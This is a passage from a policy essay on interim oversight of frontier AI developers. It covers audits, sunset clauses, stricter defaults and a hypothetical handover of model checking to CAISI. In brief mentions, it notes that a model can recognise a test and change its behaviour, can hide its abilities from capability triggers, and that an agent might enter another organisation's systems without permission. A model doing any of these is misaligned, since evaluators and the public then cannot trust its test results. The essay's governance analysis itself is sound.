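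Some concessions cannot be split up or taken back. The United States could have rebuilt a bomb it had dismantled, but it could not have taken back knowledge of how to build one after sharing it with Soviet scientists. AI companies have the same worry about their training methods, since a rival that learns them gains permanently even if the agreement soon collapses. Such disclosures should therefore come late, or go only to inspectors who work for neither side.

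### Speed, irreversibility and verification

The ozone negotiators took 30 months to get from a framework to binding limits, and South Africa took about three years to get from its interim settlement to a certified constitution. If an AI company builds a new generation of models every four months, it will complete seven generations in 30 months. By then, the results of the first step could be about models that nobody uses any more. The parties would have to agree in advance on rules that determine the later steps, because they may not have time to negotiate each one.

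Delay is also more dangerous when the problem grows while the government is learning. The earlier example counted only the benefits lost by waiting. Suppose there is a 5% chance during the first step of an AI accident that would cause a loss of 50 and that immediate reform would have prevented. The expected loss of 2.5 lowers the value of staging from 3.5 to 1, making immediate reform the better choice.

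Irreversibility strengthens the case for testing AI systems in stages more than the case for introducing oversight in stages. If nobody could undo the full reform in the example, acting at once would be worth −1 on average, while an informative first step would still be worth 3.5. Publishing a model's weights is irreversible. A licensing law is easier to undo, which is a reason to accept some mistakes in early regulation. But regulation isn't perfectly reversible, since developers that move abroad or give up may not return when the rule is repealed.

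In the older cases, outsiders could also see whether people were keeping their promises. South Africa's judges could read the constitutional text, exporters noticed when a country raised a tariff, and CFCs leave traces in the air. In 2018, scientists reported an unexpected rise in emissions of one banned CFC. A year later they traced much of it to eastern China using measurements from South Korea and Japan, without needing permission to enter a factory. Emissions then fell.

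A training run leaves no comparable evidence of what the model has learned or whether the company kept to its waiting period, so evaluators depend on the company for access. In the example, a first step had to reveal the answer at least 40% of the time to justify the delay. Legislators who want to start with voluntary audits should therefore ask how often those audits would detect an inadequate safeguard. Developers could help measure this by disabling safeguards in a closed test environment and counting how many of these faults the auditors find.

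## How a transition fails and how to design the handover

Even a first step that produces useful information achieves little if nobody has to act on it. An interim arrangement for frontier AI can fail in six ways before shared oversight replaces it: it becomes permanent, its checks create false confidence, its members weaken or leave it, developers rush to beat its deadlines, companies or a government capture it, or its checks fall behind the technology.

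### The temporary arrangement becomes permanent

An interim arrangement can remove the pressure to replace it. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, applied provisionally from 1948, lasted 47 years, but it kept cutting tariffs. A voluntary AI accord that lasted as long would leave companies judging their own systems while those systems became far more capable.

Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to turn its Accord into binding regulation, but the Accord sets no date for deciding. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article, reports that eleven weeks passed between Amodei's first and second pacing essays without a new law or real enforcement. Congress rarely legislates that fast, so this is weak evidence that the Accord is replacing a law.

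Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, describe how a government builds up regulatory debt when it keeps relying on laws written for other purposes instead of passing suitable ones. This resembles technical debt in software, where hasty fixes make each later change harder. The June export controls on Anthropic's models fit this description. Officials lifted them after informal negotiation, which left no published rule for the next dangerous model.

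The usual remedy is to set an end date for the arrangement and name its successor at the start. But companies and evaluators will invest less in something that is about to end. Staff will look for permanent jobs as the date approaches, so the checking could be weakest in the final months.

### The checks create unwarranted confidence

Customers and legislators often know that an outsider has checked a company without knowing what was checked. Rosenbacke and colleagues expect markets to treat even their own proposed disclosures as a sign that companies have the problem under control. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It’s Not Enough*, Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project warn of "safety-washing", in which companies continue dangerously "with a stamp of approval". These are predictions, but the White House Accord makes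 them plausible because under it a company can announce that it has hired an auditor without publishing any of the auditor's findings.

An honest audit can still do harm if people read too much into it. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a company's system for monitoring its agents has a serious fault, and an audit would find such a fault 40% of the time. If the audit finds nothing, the chance of a fault falls only to 6.25%. If the company is reassured and runs twice as many agents, and the harm from a fault is proportional to the number of agents, the expected harm is 25% higher than before the audit.

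Every audit report should state the model version, the period the audit covers, what the auditor could not examine, and how many of the deliberately planted faults the auditor found. The report should lapse when the company makes a major change to the model. Publishing these details could help an attacker, however. An auditor who admits to missing 60% of the planted faults will also lose business to one who doesn't disclose such results, so a law would have to require all auditors to report the same figures.

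### Members dilute the arrangement or leave it

Safeguards put a company at a greater disadvantage when its competitors don't have them. Anthropic cited its rivals when it dropped its pledge to pause, and OpenAI gave its evaluators less access than Sam Altman had promised. According to InfoCom, Amodei himself argues that one company breaking its voluntary commitments is enough to put the public at risk.

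A company can also weaken an agreement without changing its text. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that exceptions to an evaluator's access can grow until they cover everything important, and that the conditions for a stop can be so narrow that nothing ever meets them. They want companies to record and publish every limit on access, which would at least make this kind of weakening visible.

The agreement can deal with open withdrawal by requiring notice. If companies finish a new generation of models every four months, a 30-day notice period would let a company resign shortly before a risky release. Six months would cover at least one whole generation, but companies will hesitate to join an agreement they can't leave quickly. The notice period could start at 60 days and rise to six months once a stated number of competitors have joined, because each member then loses less by staying.

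### Developers rush before a deadline

A rule announced in advance gives companies a reason to act before it applies. In 2023, several Chinese internet companies reportedly ordered about $5 billion of Nvidia chips because they feared tighter US export controls. The EU's AI Act gives developers until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. This gave developers a reason to release models early, though there is no clear evidence that any hurried because of it.

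A rush to release frontier models before a rule takes effect could cause the accident that the rule was meant to prevent. A company facing a licensing requirement on 1 June might cut its tests short to release a model on 31 May. Legislators can remove most of the benefit of rushing by applying the new duties to every model still in use, whatever its release date. They can also shorten the period between announcing a rule and enforcing it. These measures would give companies less time to prepare, and some that had acted in good faith would have to change or withdraw products they had already sold.

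### Companies or a government capture it

Charlie Bullock, senior policy director at the legal research group LawAI, told readers to judge Anthropic by its lobbying rather than by the essays of its chief executive, Dario Amodei. According to Common Dreams, Bullock claimed that the company's lobbyists had promoted only one federal bill. That bill, an industry draft from October, would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only if it posed an imminent danger of catastrophe. In November, Amodei promised to make stronger legislation one of his top priorities. As a test, Bullock proposes writing the bill that Amodei's essay describes and seeing whether Anthropic supports it.

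In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf accepts that Amodei may be sincere in proposing to slow the AI race, but observes that Anthropic was winning it at the time.

A government can capture an interim arrangement too. Officials who can block a model could use that power to reward allies or demand favours unrelated to safety. Ramzanali and Lenhart cite the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who consider this kind of "presidential regulation" less transparent, accountable and stable than statutes or ordinary agency rules. When officials lift a restriction after private talks, outsiders can't tell whether the company removed a danger or made a deal with the officials.

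Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest asking who can fire the supervisor and who pays the supervisor's pension. Neither role should belong to a company under supervision or to an official who can act without giving reasons. Separate bodies could set the tests, provide the money and issue stop orders, which a court could review. But adding bodies slows decisions, and excluding everyone with recent ties to a developer would rule out many of the few qualified people.

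### Checking capacity falls behind

*It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) cites a report that AI companies are investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which their experiments went wrong. Most may be minor, but spending only an hour on each of 20,000 incidents would take one evaluator about 11 years. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself* reports that METR found Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. At that rate, a team of constant size would build up a backlog of reviews even if it started with none.

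Hiring may not be enough. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six arrangements, from the oversight of software used in criminal sentencing to the voluntary commitments of frontier developers. Making the owner of a simple statistical tool disclose how it works can restore oversight, but disclosure helps much less when a model can recognise a test and change its behaviour. Rost scored the cases alone and offers the pattern as a hypothesis. The most capable systems in the sample also have some of the weakest institutions, so the comparison can't show whether capability or weak institutions cause the problem.

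The best response is to make each step a company takes depend on the checks of its previous one. For example, a developer might be barred from starting a large training run while more than three serious findings remain unresolved. This would sometimes delay harmless models, and an agency could block every developer by working slowly. If the agency misses its deadline, a second qualified evaluator should take over the review, so that the developer never proceeds unchecked.

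### The devices that make up a handover

A handover transfers the duties, records, staff and authority of an interim arrangement to its successor. Drafters have several devices for making it happen.

| Device | What it does | Illustrative clause | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review date | Requires a named body to reconsider the rules, which stay in force meanwhile | By 1 September each year, the agency keeps, changes or ends each test and publishes its reasons | The agency can keep everything as it is |
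| Capability trigger | Starts a stronger duty when a model reaches a measured ability | Once a model completes half of a set of AI research tasks unaided, its developer needs outside approval to use it internally | A model can hide its ability, and tests go out of date |
| Incident trigger | Starts a stronger duty after a defined event | If an agent enters another organisation's systems without permission, the developer halts similar tests within 24 hours | The company gains by classifying the event as something else |
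| Sunset clause | Ends a rule on a fixed date unless someone renews it | The agreement ends on 1 August 2028 unless Congress extends it | Everything depends on what applies the next day |
| Notice before exit | Keeps a departing member's duties in force for a time | A member can leave six months after telling the others, and any existing stop outlasts its membership | The company can move the work elsewhere first |
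| Transfer clause | Gives the successor the records, staff and test methods | Evaluators hand over their files 15 months before the agreement ends and update them monthly | Companies may claim that the files contain trade secrets |

Even a trigger that seems automatic requires someone to use judgement. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that fixed rules only move discretion into defining, measuring and verifying the trigger. If a company decides whether its own model has reached a threshold, the trigger adds little to self-governance. The successor should measure this if it is ready. Otherwise, an evaluator the company can't dismiss should do it.

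The transfer clause probably needs the most attention at the start. Evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI work under confidentiality terms, so a new agency might inherit only their redacted reports. It would also need raw test results, incident logs, unresolved findings, and the reasons for each decision to override a warning or take no action. To tell whether a new model was more dangerous than an old one, it would need the secret test questions, the scoring software, and the exact settings of each test. A company is more likely to agree to all this when it wants public credit for admitting evaluators than when the agreement is about to end.

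Some of what the interim evaluators know won't be in their files, so some of them should work at the successor for several months before it takes over, under rules that stop them from taking secret tests to a future employer. Their own organisations would lose scarce staff while still having models to check.

### What should apply on the day after expiry

When an interim arrangement expires, its sunset clause can either leave no rule in place or bring in a stricter one. Suppose the interim rules cost a developer $100 million a year and the proposed successor would cost $150 million. If the interim rules expire with no replacement, the developer saves $150 million a year by blocking the successor, which it can do just by causing delay.

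Now suppose that a stricter rule takes effect when the arrangement lapses, and that this rule would cost the developer $400 million a year, $250 million more than the successor would. The developer would do better to negotiate than to block the successor, and might offer money or expert staff to help get it ready.

An American programme for protecting chemical plants from terrorists shows how easily a rule can lapse. In July 2023 the House of Representatives voted 409 to 1 to extend the programme, but one senator objected to a quick vote in the Senate. The programme expired, and federal officials lost their authority to inspect the plants.

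A stricter default also gives its supporters a reason to delay. Those who prefer the $400 million rule may reject a reasonable successor. Legislators may refuse to let a very harsh default take effect. A 1997 law set a formula that later required large cuts in what Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, paid doctors. Congress postponed the cuts 17 times between 2003 and 2014, then abolished the formula. Developers would not take an AI default seriously if they expected legislators to do the same to it.

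The default should therefore put pressure on developers without harming their users. A ban on all frontier models would cut off hospitals and banks, so Congress would probably postpone it. Barring each company from training runs larger than its largest completed run would leave existing services running. It would also hurt developers more with each month of delay, because they could not build their next generation of larger models. Because better algorithms can produce more capable models without more computation, a default that lasted years would need to limit capability too.

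### Who can enact the stricter default

Only Congress can impose a lasting, stricter default on every developer operating in the United States. The president can issue an order under existing powers, such as export controls, but a successor can reverse it. The Accord's signatories could write a stricter default into a contract, but it would bind only them.

In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin gives the Democrats at least 250 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. An AI bill would normally need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, which lets a minority of senators block a vote. Wiblin thinks 60 votes are probably achievable. Overriding a veto by President Trump would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Even with every Democrat in favour, that would require about 40 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. Wiblin thinks those votes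 would be hard to find unless the rules were too weak to be of much use. He suggests putting the rules in must-pass legislation, which a president is less willing to veto.

Once Congress had enacted a stricter default, the same obstacles would protect it from repeal.

State legislatures could enact their own defaults for developers doing business in their states, unless Congress overrode them. In Europe, the Commission would have to propose the change, and the European Parliament and the member states' governments would have to approve it.

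One American bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, already starts with the strict rule. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in September 2026. It would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause the development of advanced AI until comprehensive federal regulations were in place. The pause would give developers a strong reason to help finish those regulations, but it would also give supporters of a permanent halt a reason to prolong the work. The bill would also have to get past the same likely veto.

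### A handover over 18 months

Suppose Congress passes a law, effective 1 February 2027, that transfers the checking of frontier models from private auditors to CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office. The Accord's signatories are due to have minimum standards for their internal controls the day before, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), but everything after 31 January in this example is invented.

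| Deadline | Responsible body | Required step | If the body misses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 February 2027 | Developers | Keep outside auditors in place, with six months' notice to end their access | The developer cannot release a new frontier model |
| 1 May 2027 | Developers and auditors | Give CAISI all records and test methods, then update them monthly | The developer responsible cannot start a large training run |
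| 1 September 2027 | CAISI | Employ 60 specialists, including 15 on loan from auditors | The Commerce Department pays outside evaluators to fill the gap |
| 1 December 2027 | CAISI | Find at least 15 of 20 faults that an independent team has planted in test systems | CAISI repeats the test by 1 June with new faults |
| 1 March 2028 | GAO, Congress's auditors | Certify whether CAISI is ready | The auditors continue, and GAO explains the delay to Congress |
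| 1 August 2028 | CAISI | Take over, if GAO has certified it | No developer can train a model with more computation than its own largest earlier run |

Developers deliver their records on time, but CAISI has hired only 38 specialists by September. The Commerce Department pays for outside help. In a December test, CAISI finds nine of the 20 faults and the auditors find 14. GAO reports on 1 March that CAISI isn't ready. CAISI borrows more staff and tries again in June, but finds only 13.

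CAISI therefore misses the 1 August deadline, and the limit on training runs takes effect that day. Existing models stay in service, and the private auditors keep checking them. Two developers that had planned larger runs for September lend engineers to CAISI to explain how their monitoring works. CAISI finds 16 of 20 new faults in October. GAO certifies it on 1 November, which ends the limit and completes the handover three months late.

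If the arrangement had lapsed with no rule to follow it, the auditors would have lost their access on 1 August. CAISI would have had no authority to replace them, even though it could already find most of the planted faults.

The developers can fairly complain that they lost three months because a government office couldn't hire enough people. Better funding for CAISI would reduce this unfairness, but the law can't make every delay harmless to them. If developers lost nothing from delays, the public would bear the risk of unchecked models, and the companies would have less reason to help.

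At four months per generation, developers would also complete four generations during the 18 months, so the test methods that CAISI received in May 2027 might be useless by the following summer. The monthly updates therefore matter more than the first delivery, and the planted faults have to change each time.

### The objection that interim governance legitimises the race

Some critics oppose any interim arrangement because they want developers to stop. Häggström compares AI development to driving through thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon. Amodei wants to slow the car, but Häggström thinks the driver has to stop. He supports "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness" (SURA), which calls on OpenAI and Anthropic to stop regardless of what their rivals do. The blogger Scott Alexander has argued against SURA. Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum,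 have published critical replies to Alexander.

One criticism is that evaluators and waiting periods make a reckless project look responsible. Westover and Sheffield argue that approving models one by one is bound to fail, because neither scientists nor regulators can reliably determine how dangerous a model may become. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, says nothing in Amodei's plan would stop AI progress from accelerating dramatically.

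Amodei replies that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that he believes companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz says Amodei doesn't explain why he believes companies can build it safely, or how he would discover that he was wrong. Mowshowitz also wants him to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant developer and country took part, since the argument about authoritarian states would no longer apply.

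A stronger defence of interim governance is that a halt would require many of the same capabilities. Someone would have to know where the chips were, recognise a forbidden training run and have the authority to stop it. Evaluators who learn how a developer works would be useful for enforcing a pause, and a stricter default could mean that a failed handover leads to a pause. No government has yet ordered a halt, so removing the evaluators now would leave developers racing with fewer people watching.

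That defence fails if the evaluators' presence persuades legislators that a halt is unnecessary. An arrangement is less likely to have this effect if it specifies in advance which findings would stop development and who would give the order. Without such conditions, Westover and Sheffield can fairly call it a stamp of approval.

### The objection that it hardens untested rules

Other critics think interim governance would regulate too much. The presidential adviser David Sacks calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". Ya Libnan reports his argument that large developers can absorb the fixed costs, but that the rules would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. A compliance programme costing $20 million a year would take 0.1% of a company's revenue if it had $20 billion in annual revenue, but 20% if it had $100 million.

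Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that the largest companies can bear such costs most easily. They suggest rules that depend on a model's capability, and supervisory services that smaller developers could share, but expect these only to narrow the gap. Amodei would exempt smaller companies altogether. That largely answers Sacks's point about custom models, but it would also exempt small models that worry some safety advocates because users can download them and remove their safeguards. Extending frontier audits to all small models would prove Sacks right, so any rules for them would have to be much cheaper to follow.

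Temporary rules can also become hard to change before anyone knows whether they work. Auditors who are paid to run a test will defend it, and so will large companies that have already learned to pass it. Ramzanali and Lenhart want more regulation than Sacks does, including a new expert agency, but their account of regulatory debt supports this part of the objection.

Waiting doesn't prevent untested rules, however. The government improvised with export controls in June, and a serious accident could lead Congress to write harsher rules within days. According to Wiblin, 67% of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly, and only 2% think too slowly. A trial with review dates would give legislators some evidence before they faced pressure to act.

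A stricter default is also untested, so it should cover only the parts of the arrangement that would be most dangerous to lose. Paperwork requirements that have produced nothing useful in two years could expire without replacement, which would partly answer opponents of regulation. The stricter default would apply if outside evaluators lost their access or if nobody had the authority to halt a dangerous training run.
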